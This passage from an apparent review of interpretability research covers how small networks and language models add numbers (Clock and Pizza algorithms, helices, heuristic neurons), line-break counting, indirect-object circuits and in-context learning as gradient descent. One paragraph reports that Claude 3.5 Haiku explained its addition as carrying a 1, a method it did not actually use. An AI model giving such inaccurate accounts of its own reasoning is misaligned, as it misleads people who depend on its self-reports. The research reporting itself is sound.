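To get from the line to the answer, the network has to double the angle. It can do this with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ for every $t$ (the two never differ by more than about 0.17). Subtracting the absolute values of the average's two coordinates therefore gives approximately

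$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b)$$

and the same trick with the circle turned by 45 degrees gives the sine. Two ReLU neurons are enough for each absolute value. The score of an answer $c$ is then

$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The Clock's score has the same formula without the first factor, so only the Pizza's scores get weaker when the inputs are far apart on the circle. Here are four sums that all equal 4 on a twelve-hour clock, where 12 is written as 0. The frequency is 1.

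| Sum | Difference | Clock's score for 4 | Pizza's score for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 + 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 + 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, 11 and 5 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the clock. The average of 0 and 6 is also the centre, although 0 + 6 has a different answer. In both cases the Pizza gives every possible answer a score of 0, so it can't identify the right one, while the Clock gets both right. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the Pizza's scores still shrink to about 3% of full strength for the pairs closest to opposite.

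When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the vectors that represent the input numbers, the accuracy of the network with fixed attention dropped to zero at certain differences between $a$ and $b$, while the accuracy of the standard transformer did not depend on the difference. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores of the network with fixed attention, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

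That network made up for the weakness by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The standard transformer needed only three circles to get every sum right.

The two networks also responded differently to small changes in their inputs. The Pizza algorithm adds the two points before doing anything else, so the same small change to either point should affect the scores in the same way. The effects of the two changes had a similarity of 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the standard transformer.

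To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers with different blends of fixed and standard attention. As the share of standard attention rose, the learned algorithm changed fairly abruptly from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks needed a larger share of standard attention to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the neuron layers more capable but does little for attention. Some networks may have used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

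These comparisons covered only the networks that arranged the numbers in almost perfect circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve, and the paper did not work out how those networks add. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a "robust empirical regularity" and cites seven studies that found it. Both findings can be right if many networks learn imperfect circles, but it is still unclear what share of trained networks the Clock and the Pizza describe.

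### From adding numbers to combining shuffles

A similar dispute arose over a harder task, in which a network can learn to work out the single shuffle equivalent to two in a row. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, and doing one of these shuffles after another always gives the same result as some single shuffle among the 120. Like the numbers on a clock face under addition, the shuffles form what mathematicians call a group, but the order in which they are combined matters.

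Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all tasks that combine two elements of a group. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. In their account, the network looks up the matrices of its two inputs, $a$ and $b$, multiplies them in its neurons, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for a possible answer $c$. The score of $c$ is the sum of the final matrix's diagonal entries, which is largest when that matrix is the identity, as it is for the correct answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm.

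In a network trained to combine shuffles, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its output scores. One assigns each shuffle a four-by-four matrix, and the other records only whether the shuffle is odd or even. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the directions in the neurons' activations that held the four-by-four matrix of the combined shuffle, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55. But these directions accounted for only 11% of the variance in the activations of the neurons concerned. The researchers did not explain in detail how ReLU neurons would multiply such matrices, or what most of the neurons' activity was for.

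Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks with the same design and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the input to most neurons takes only a few distinct values. For example, a neuron might check whether two shuffles, one after the other, move the card in place 5 to place 1. The five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron subtracts the value of the place where the first shuffle puts the card from place 5. It then adds the value of the place from which the second shuffle moves a card to place 1. The total is zero exactly when these two places are the same, which means that the card has moved from 5 to 1.

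If the neuron is active, the card has not made that move, so the network can rule out the 24 shuffles that include it. Mathematicians call such a set of shuffles a coset. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers the cases where the total is negative. Checks of this kind for all 25 pairs of places are enough to identify any shuffle. The subtractive network for athletes' names uses the same method, where two scores cancel only if the names belong together.

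Stander and colleagues tested the account by changing the networks. If all that matters is whether the total is zero, an absolute value should work better than a ReLU, because it also detects negative totals. Making this replacement reduced the loss from about 0.000002 to less than a millionth of that. Reversing the signs of both inputs left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to zero.

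They also argued that cosets explain most of the earlier evidence. Any function that is constant on certain cosets is a combination of a few representations, so a network that counts how many of these cosets an answer shares with the combined shuffle produces scores that correlate with the predicted ones. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except for the odd-or-even representation, which needs only ordinary numbers.

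### What the proofs showed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. The four-row representation has five evenly spaced vectors, one for each place, and the matrix of a shuffle moves these vectors just as the shuffle moves the cards. A neuron's five values come from measuring the five vectors along one fixed direction. The output weights come from the same vectors.

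In the networks that fit the account, all 25 pairs of places use the same fixed direction, so an answer's score depends only on its difference from the right answer. A network that matched this description exactly would therefore get every input right if it got one right.

That makes a compact proof of a network's accuracy possible. Wu and colleagues built the ideal version of each network, checked it with a single input, and then bounded how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. The results below are for 100 networks trained on the shuffles.

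| Basis of the proof | Average accuracy guaranteed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Five vectors and a shared direction | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets only | 0% | not reported |

The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. It requires a neuron's input to be constant on each coset but does not specify the values. If places 2 and 3 had the same value, the neuron could not distinguish them, and the account does not rule this out. It also leaves the output weights largely undetermined and ignores the bias. A proof has to hold for the worst case of all of these, so the 0% guarantee shows that the account is incomplete but not that it is wrong.

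Chughtai and colleagues identified the right representations but not which combinations of matrix entries each neuron uses, so they could not explain the multiplication step. They also could not explain why networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, the more common one needs at least 25 neurons, while the other needs 100 because its smallest set of vectors has ten members instead of five.

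The new account is also incomplete. It guaranteed nearly 100% for roughly half of the networks and nothing for most of the others. The description did not fit 45 of the 100 networks, because in some the direction varied from neuron to neuron and in others some of the 25 pairs were missing. For the remaining 55, the average guarantee was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier papers described, so both papers were right about the neurons, but each presented part of the mechanism as the whole.

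Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew could not fit the coset account, and the results were in the same direction as before. Such results are therefore only weak evidence for the account, although different results could have refuted it.

### Approximate remainders

In 2025, two papers with largely the same authors argued that the disagreement over modular addition was mostly an illusion. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposed that all the networks follow an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that one can find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Thirteen numbers fit the first remainder (3, 10, 17 and so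 on), seven fit the second, and only 10 fits both.

Each frequency in a network is supposed to correspond to one remainder. With a modulus of 66 and a frequency of 11, a wave repeats every six numbers, so a neuron responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and 18, which belong to an exact coset. With a modulus of 67, the wave doesn't quite repeat every six numbers, but each step of six shifts it by only 1/67 of a cycle. The neuron therefore responds similarly to 0, 6, 12 and 18, which belong to what McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. The network finds the sum by combining several approximate cosets.

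McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of making the right answer outscore every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum score. Networks that learned their own vectors for the input numbers used only a handful of frequencies, and that number grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. But networks with one hidden layer and fixed input vectors learned a number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus. Adding a layer or learned vectors removed this difference, and the researchers said they did not know why.

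Their evidence about individual neurons covers a wide range of networks with one to four layers. In the first layer, nearly every neuron received the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ with the same frequency. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy under most training settings. In the later layers of transformers, fitting the neurons also required waves in $a+b$.

The claim that neurons follow waves is well supported, but describing the networks with the Chinese remainder theorem adds less than it seems to. A ReLU neuron whose input is a wave is active on a stretch of the circle, and the definition counts any stretch, even the entire circle, as an approximate coset. Once we know that the neurons follow waves, we therefore learn nothing more from finding that they are active on approximate cosets.

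Frequencies also differ from remainders in how they identify the answer. A remainder modulo 7 leaves 13 candidates, but with a prime modulus a single frequency already gives the right answer the highest score. More frequencies increase its lead, as in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, rather than eliminating candidates. McCracken and colleagues themselves note that networks can solve the task with one frequency, though they rarely do.

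McCracken and colleagues also loosened their theory as they worked. They first expected networks to learn the exact theorem when the modulus has factors. They did find a preference for frequencies that divide the modulus, but networks often learned only one of these alongside others that do not divide it. They then widened the definition to include approximate cosets. This may well be the right generalisation, but it fits more possible networks than the original hypothesis, so it is harder to refute.

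They define their algorithm so that the Clock and the Pizza are both ways of carrying it out. They conjecture that the claim extends to other groups, and cite Stander and colleagues' results for permutations, which they describe as refuting the account based on representations. But Wu and colleagues had already shown that the same neurons fit both that account and Stander and colleagues' own.

### One shape for both networks?

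The other paper makes a more specific claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that networks said to use the Clock actually use the Pizza's disc. Their starting point is again the input to a first-layer neuron,

$$\cos(wa+\phi) + \cos(wb+\chi)$$

where $\phi$ and $\chi$ are shifts that differ from neuron to neuron. If $\phi$ and $\chi$ are equal in every neuron, two numbers are enough to describe the inputs of all the neurons with that frequency. Those two numbers are the coordinates of the Pizza's average, up to a factor of two. If $\phi$ and $\chi$ are independent, it takes four numbers, and the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring.

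Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks of four kinds to add modulo 59. Transformers with fixed or standard attention had nearly equal shifts, as did simple networks that add the two input vectors. Networks that receive the two vectors side by side had independent shifts, and their representations formed a torus. The two kinds of transformer were more similar to each other than either was to the simple networks. They also examined a transformer that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. For one frequency, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs, and the points filled a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

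This argument is stronger than a new definition would be because it rests on re-examining the network that had served as an example of the Clock. But Zhong and colleagues had measured a difference in how the networks behave, and it still needs an explanation. On their scale for the scores of right answers, a value near 1 means that the scores do not depend on $a-b$. The value was 0.85 for the standard transformer and 0.17 for the one with fixed attention. Small pushes to the two inputs also had different effects in the standard transformer, which would not happen if it merely added two points and passed the total to its neurons.

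The remaining 1% of variance may matter. For nearly opposite inputs, the average lies close to the centre of the disc, where a small extra signal from attention could decide the answer. Alternatively, many networks labelled as Clocks may have depended considerably on $a-b$, because Zhong and colleagues counted any score of 0.4 or higher on their scale as typical of the Clock. That dependence would fit a disc better than a pure Clock.

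### How the shifts produce both formulas

A short calculation shows how closely the two algorithms are related. Suppose neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU, a common simplification in the theory. Squaring the sum of two waves produces, among other terms, $\cos(w(a+b)+\phi+\chi)$. Let the weight from the neuron to answer $c$ be $\cos(wc+\phi+\chi)$, and average over many neurons whose shifts are spread evenly around the circle.

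| Shifts | Average score of the answer $c$ |
|---|---|
| Equal in each neuron | $\cos^2\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos w(a+b-c)$ |
| Independent | $\tfrac12\cos w(a+b-c)$ |

With equal shifts, this is the Pizza's formula except that the first factor is squared. With independent shifts, it is the Clock's formula up to a constant, even though attention performs no multiplication. Neurons of the same type can therefore behave like either algorithm. A network that adds its two input vectors must have equal shifts, because it applies the same weights to both, while a network that receives them side by side can have either equal or independent shifts.

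Trained weights closely match the case of equal shifts. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a modulus of 23 and trained a network that adds its input vectors and has 512 ReLU neurons. Each neuron learned a single frequency, and the shift in its output weights was twice the shift in its input weights. Among neurons with the same frequency, the shifts were spread almost evenly. He, Wang and colleagues compare the process to majority voting, in which the errors of individual neurons cancel.

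The cancellation is incomplete. If a network with equal shifts uses all frequencies equally, the squared factor leaves peaks at the wrong answers $2a$ and $2b$. Each is half as high as the peak at $a+b$, so the network still gives the right answer.

He and colleagues also explain why two networks with the same design can end up with different frequencies. At the start of training, each neuron contains a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts strongest, with its input and output shifts best aligned, grows fastest and displaces the others. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks trained on shuffles also varied in the number and choice of representations they learned, depending on the random seed. They called this weak universality, meaning that the networks share principles but not specific parts.

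*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single neuron trained on modular addition can fail to learn a single frequency. Networks with hundreds of neurons may behave differently, since many of the theorems about them assume a large width. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) makes the more general point that training will not necessarily find waves just because they can solve modular addition. It tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data, whereas earlier theories assumed them from the start.

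### Agreement at a coarser level

The recent work has settled part of the dispute. Most of the networks that researchers have examined closely use waves at a limited set of frequencies, and the idea of two unrelated algorithms, one for each kind of attention, now looks doubtful. Agreement on the rest depends on describing the networks less precisely. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the disc and the torus as one family because the disc is a flattened torus. But flattening discards information, because opposite pairs with different sums stay apart on the torus and all land at the centre of the disc.

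If we remove all but one frequency from a network, the disc account implies that it will fail on pairs that are nearly opposite, and the torus account implies that it will not. The universal algorithm, which combines several approximate cosets, implies neither. It correctly describes what the networks have in common, but the older, narrower accounts are more useful for predicting errors. Zhong and colleagues reported this single-frequency test in detail for only two networks. Running it on the hundreds of transformers from 2025 would show whether those with standard attention fail on nearly opposite pairs, as a pure disc requires, or whether their attention prevents these failures.

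## Do large language models reuse the algorithms found in small ones?

When large language models do ordinary addition, they represent numbers with waves, much as small networks do in modular addition. But they also estimate the size of the answer, apply many narrow rules, and use some of the same parts for other tasks. The main evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier, so the strongest current models may work differently.

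### Numbers as waves

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, extra training on sums of numbers up to 260, after which it got 99.7% of new sums right. They broke down each layer's effect on the scores of possible answers into waves. Long waves raised the scores of all numbers near the right answer. Short waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raised the scores of numbers that shared a property with the right answer, such as being even or having the same last digit.

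They then removed one group of waves at a time, from the attention layers, the MLP layers or both. The table shows the accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without the long waves in the MLPs, the model tended to get the last digit right but miss the answer by 10, 50 or 100. Without the short waves in attention, its errors were smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly determines the last digit. These roles overlap, though. Removing the short waves from the MLPs lowered accuracy by less than two points when attention kept its short waves, but by 51 points when those had already been removed.

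Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without extra training: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the representation of a number $a$ with nine quantities,

$$a, \quad \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

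As $a$ increases, it moves along a line and around four circles at once, so they call this shape a helix.

To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with the helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activations. Nine directions chosen by a standard statistical method raised it by 6.1, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.1. A helix fitted to numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. For some other tasks, including integer division, the helix did worse than the statistical method, so it probably isn't the model's whole representation of a number.

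We can follow 36 + 59 around the circle with period 10, where each step is 36 degrees. The number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The two angles add up to 540, which is 180 degrees after a full turn, the position of every number that ends in 5. If all four circles count equally, the possible answers get these scores:

| Answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
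| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The wrong answers that score closest to the correct one are off by exactly 10. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of mistake in language models, where 93% of GPT-J's errors and all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's were multiples of 10. But a person who forgets to carry a 1 is also off by 10, so the errors alone are weak evidence that a model uses waves.

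In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the helices of the two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept the most influential 1% of neurons and held the rest at their averages, the model still got 80% of the sums right. Replacing the inputs to those neurons with fitted waves and straight lines in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ preserved about three quarters of that performance. Each fit used 27 adjustable numbers to describe a neuron's behaviour on 10,000 sums.

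Kantamneni and Tegmark call this method the Clock, after the algorithm that multiplies sines and cosines to add two angles. However, they could not find the multiplication in GPT-J. The Pizza algorithm also starts with numbers on circles and ends with waves in $a+b$, so the evidence for the helices does not show whether the model uses the Clock, the Pizza, or neither.

### Neurons as rules of thumb

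Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a rather different conclusion by studying individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on all four basic arithmetic operations. In their account, each important neuron implements a simple rule, or heuristic. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. On 226 − 68, this neuron slightly raises the score of 158, and many neurons with other rules raise it further.

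Nikankin and colleagues first looked for the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter for arithmetic. On a scale where the intact model scores 1 and a model with every part held at its average scores 0, the model scored 0.96 with only the selected parts left intact. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for good performance, or 3,200 for each operation. They matched 91% of these neurons to a heuristic, but they drew up the list of heuristics after looking at the neurons and required only a 60% overlap for a match, so this share is less impressive than it sounds.

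The interventions are better evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems where that heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of unrelated heuristic neurons. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than problems it got right, but those neurons pushed the right answer less strongly. So the model does not seem to fail because too few heuristics apply.

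Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe how such rules fit together in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They imitated the model's MLPs with a transcoder, a wider layer in which few features are active at once, and traced which features influenced the answer. For 36 + 59, the tracing found two main paths:

1. On the rough path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers. That one activates a feature for a sum near 92.
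2. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits. That one activates a feature for a sum ending in 5.
3. The two paths together favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described writing down a 5 and carrying a 1. The model had presumably learned this method from explanations in its training text, but it did not use the method to compute the answer.

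The step for pairs of digits is necessary because transcoder features are subject to the same constraint that ruled out the three-neuron scheme for storing facts. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" worked directly from the two numbers and was active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its total input over those two sums equals its total input over 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it would also have to be active on at least one of these. A feature for one pair, such as 6 and 9, avoids the problem because it is the AND of two features.

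Since a transcoder only approximates the model, interventions on the model itself provide better evidence. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the rough path stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92. The two paths seem separable, but the account doesn't fully predict what happens when one is disturbed.

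### Where the accounts of addition agree

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. Consider a neuron that computes

$$\text{ReLU}\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi(a+b-5)}{10} - \tfrac12\right)$$

A component that is active only on sums ending in 4, 5 or 6 follows a heuristic, but Kantamneni and Tegmark would also describe it as a wave with period 10. Similarly, the long and short waves in GPT-2-XL correspond to the rough path and the last-digit path in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In every account, the model adds up many weak signals, and the right answer scores highest because nearly all of them support it. The small networks for modular addition work this way too.

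Waves do not fully describe how these models add. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some important features respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, a pattern that none of the four periods fits well. The sum's helix also had less influence on Llama 3.1 8B than on the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's different type of MLP is the reason, and they accept that a model may combine the Clock with other methods.

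The two accounts conflict over how general the method is. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor pure memorisation, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the models learn a complex mathematical algorithm. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a direct comparison is possible. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced neurons' inputs with values predicted by their account, which is a more demanding test than switching neurons off. Applying the same test to Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, on the same neurons, would show which description preserves more of the model's accuracy. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models an open problem.

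Even if the waves are the right description, they differ from those in the small networks. A small network trained to add modulo 113 can use almost any small set of frequencies, and which ones it uses varies with the random starting weights. Language models use periods that suit decimal numbers. They also need some measure of size, because ordinary sums do not wrap around and numbers such as 95 and 195 share the same position on all four circles. These results apply to models that treat a number such as 59 as one token. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that models which split numbers into single digits, such as Gemma-2-9B, must take further steps to combine the digits.

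### Counting characters on a curve

Attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku also use a geometric representation of numbers to predict line breaks, a task that has little to do with arithmetic problems. When a text has a fixed maximum line length, the model has to track how many characters are already on the line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with lines of up to 50 characters. The current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten, including its full stop and the space before it. Only eight are left, so the model should start a new line.

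The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve that mostly fits into six dimensions. The curve is a compromise between a straight line and a separate dimension for each count. On a straight line, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the largest counts had enormous activations, while separate dimensions would require 150 of them. The curve resembles a helix but is less regular than the waves in modular addition, and the model represents large counts less precisely than small ones.

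Certain attention heads compare the count with the line width. A simplified version with one circle shows how this works. Let $i$ be the count, $k$ the width and $w$ the angle per character. An attention head multiplies a vector from the current token with a vector from an earlier one, here the last line break. If it first rotates the count by $r$ characters, the result is

$$\cos w(i+r)\cos wk + \sin w(i+r)\sin wk = \cos w(k-i-r)$$

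This is largest when exactly $r$ characters are left. It is the Clock's identity with a minus sign. Researchers could not find the required multiplication in GPT-J, but here attention is an obvious place for it, because attention already multiplies vectors. However, the head only has to produce one number, whereas addition requires a new position on the circle. Claude 3.5 Haiku has several such heads with different values of $r$, and together they estimate the remaining space more exactly than any one could alone.

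Two interventions support this account. Replacing the part of the activations in the six dimensions with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a new line. Removing those dimensions substantially harmed the model's predictions only where a new line was due. Gurnee and colleagues also found that some of the heads attend to "@@" in records of code changes, where it marks a place to start counting from. When they put "@@" into the ordinary sentence about aluminium, the heads attended to it and the model's prediction of a new line was disrupted. Most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect. This is good evidence for the account because the researchers used it to find an error on an unusual input.

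The count itself comes from a messier process, in which several heads estimate it from the number of tokens, at about four characters each, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Five heads in the first layer give a good estimate, and heads in the next layer improve it. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* also reports features that respond to particular ranges of positions in other models, but finds that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

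### Two heads or twenty-six

In the indirect-object task, a model has to complete a sentence like "After Mary and John reached the park, John threw a ball to". The answer is Mary, the name that has appeared only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small does this and described a circuit (the set of parts that carry out a task) made up of 26 attention heads in seven groups.

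1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before and record where.
2. Other heads bring this information to the end of the sentence, where it stops the next group from attending to "John".
3. The last group attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output.

When Wang and colleagues held every other head at its average output, the gap between the scores of the two names was 87% of its usual size. They also used the account to predict mistakes. When the sentence mentioned Mary a second time, repetition no longer distinguished the two names, and the model preferred John in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John did not cause this increase.

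A network trained only on this task can solve it with a much smaller circuit. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, used a version of the task with a vocabulary of six names and two markers. With one attention head, the network narrowed the answer to the two names in the sequence but could not choose between them. With two heads in one layer, it was always right. Roughly, the first head raises the scores of both names, and the second raises the right name's score and lowers the wrong one's. If each effect has a size of 1, the right name gets 1 + 1 = 2 and the wrong one gets 1 − 1 = 0.

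GPT-2 mostly avoids attending to the repeated name, while the small network subtracts that name's score, so the small circuit is not just a compact version of the one in GPT-2. Architecture also affects which method a network learns. A network with one head in each of two layers learned a third method, in which the second head depends on the output of the first.

The tasks are also too different to support a strong conclusion about size. Adhikari's network was trained on all 60 possible sequences, so its perfect score doesn't show that it could handle new ones. Its names were always in the same three positions, whereas GPT-2 had to find them in 15 kinds of English sentence. GPT-2 also has to choose a name over every other word in its vocabulary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts its accuracy at about 80%, although Wang and colleagues found that it ranked the right name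 above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

### What ordinary training changes

Adhikari suggests that GPT-2's circuit is larger because the model had to learn many tasks at once, but did not test this. Zhou and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of training on ordinary text, in their case for addition. They trained a model with GPT-2-XL's architecture on addition alone, starting from random weights. It reached 94.4% accuracy, compared with 99.7% for the model that had first learned from ordinary text. The model trained only on addition had no short waves and was often wrong by one.

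The network seems to have lacked the right number vectors. GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, reached only 54% accuracy when trained on addition from scratch. When Zhou and colleagues gave it number vectors learned from ordinary text, kept those fixed and trained everything else from random weights, it reached 100% with all five random seeds. Training on ordinary text had therefore produced a representation that training on sums alone did not. Small networks trained only on modular addition do learn waves, but the answers in that task wrap around, so the two kinds of network may have similar waves for different reasons.

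This experiment is also evidence that spare capacity alone is not a sufficient explanation. GPT-2-XL had the same capacity in both cases, yet it learned a cruder method when trained on only one task. The corresponding experiment for the indirect-object task would be to train a network of GPT-2's size on that task alone and count the heads it uses.

Learning many tasks also allows a model to reuse parts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in academic citations, where the model can calculate the year of publication from the volume number. If a journal's first volume appeared in 1960, volume 36 dates from 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. In GPT-2, the indirect-object circuit includes induction heads, which normally help continue repeated text but here signal where a name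 appeared before. Training on only one task would not favor parts that work in such different settings.

Large models also have parts that can stand in for one another. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three heads that mainly copy the right name in GPT-2, the gap between the two names' scores shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over. They suggested dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, as the cause. But McGrath and colleagues later found similar compensation in language models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. Removing a part of a large model may therefore have little effect even if the model normally relies on it. In the small network that adds modulo 113, by contrast, deleting any one of the five frequencies did considerable damage.

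## Is learning from examples in the prompt a form of gradient descent?

A one-layer network with simplified attention, trained on linear regression, carries out a step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. Deeper networks trained on the same task use a faster method. There is much weaker evidence that language models trained on ordinary text learn from their prompts by gradient descent. Experiments on those models suggest instead that some attention heads represent which task the examples demonstrate.

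In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Given "hot, cold; tall, short; fast", a language model will usually continue with "slow". Because the weights don't change, any gradient descent would have to happen in the activations, updating a small model that exists only while the network processes the prompt.

### How attention can take a gradient step

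Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) worked this out for linear regression in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Each prompt contains $N$ examples, each a list of numbers $x_i$ with an output $y_i = w \cdot x_i$. The hidden weights $w$ differ from prompt to prompt, and the network has to predict the output for a new input $x$.

Gradient descent can estimate $w$ by starting from zero and reducing the loss

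$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

At $w = 0$ the gradient is $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. One step of size $\eta$ therefore moves the estimate to $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction for the new input is

$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

An attention head can compute this sum. It takes the dot product of the current position's query vector with each earlier position's key vector, and the result determines how much of that earlier position's value the head adds to its output. If the query is $x$, the keys are the $x_i$ and the values are the $y_i$, the total is $\sum_i y_i (x_i \cdot x)$, and the output weights can supply the factor $\eta/N$. Ordinary attention uses the softmax function to turn the dot products into positive weights that add up to 1. The construction leaves this step out, which makes it linear attention.

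Suppose the prompt contains the input (1, 0) with output 2 and the input (1, 1) with output 3. The weights $w = (2, 1)$ fit both examples, so the right answer for the new input (1, 2) is 4. The dot products of the new input with the two examples are 1 and 3. With $\eta = 1$, one step of gradient descent gives a prediction of ½(2 × 1 + 3 × 3) = 5.5, which is too high. The next three steps give 3.75, 4.25 and 4.06.

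*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) had already included this formula as a simple baseline, which estimates $w$ by averaging the products $y_i x_i$. The paper also introduced a training set-up that several later papers adopted.

### What a trained layer learns

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples of ten numbers each. They compared it with one step of gradient descent, using the step size that worked best on average. On 10,000 new tasks, the two made nearly the same predictions, and their predictions changed by nearly the same amount when the new input changed slightly.

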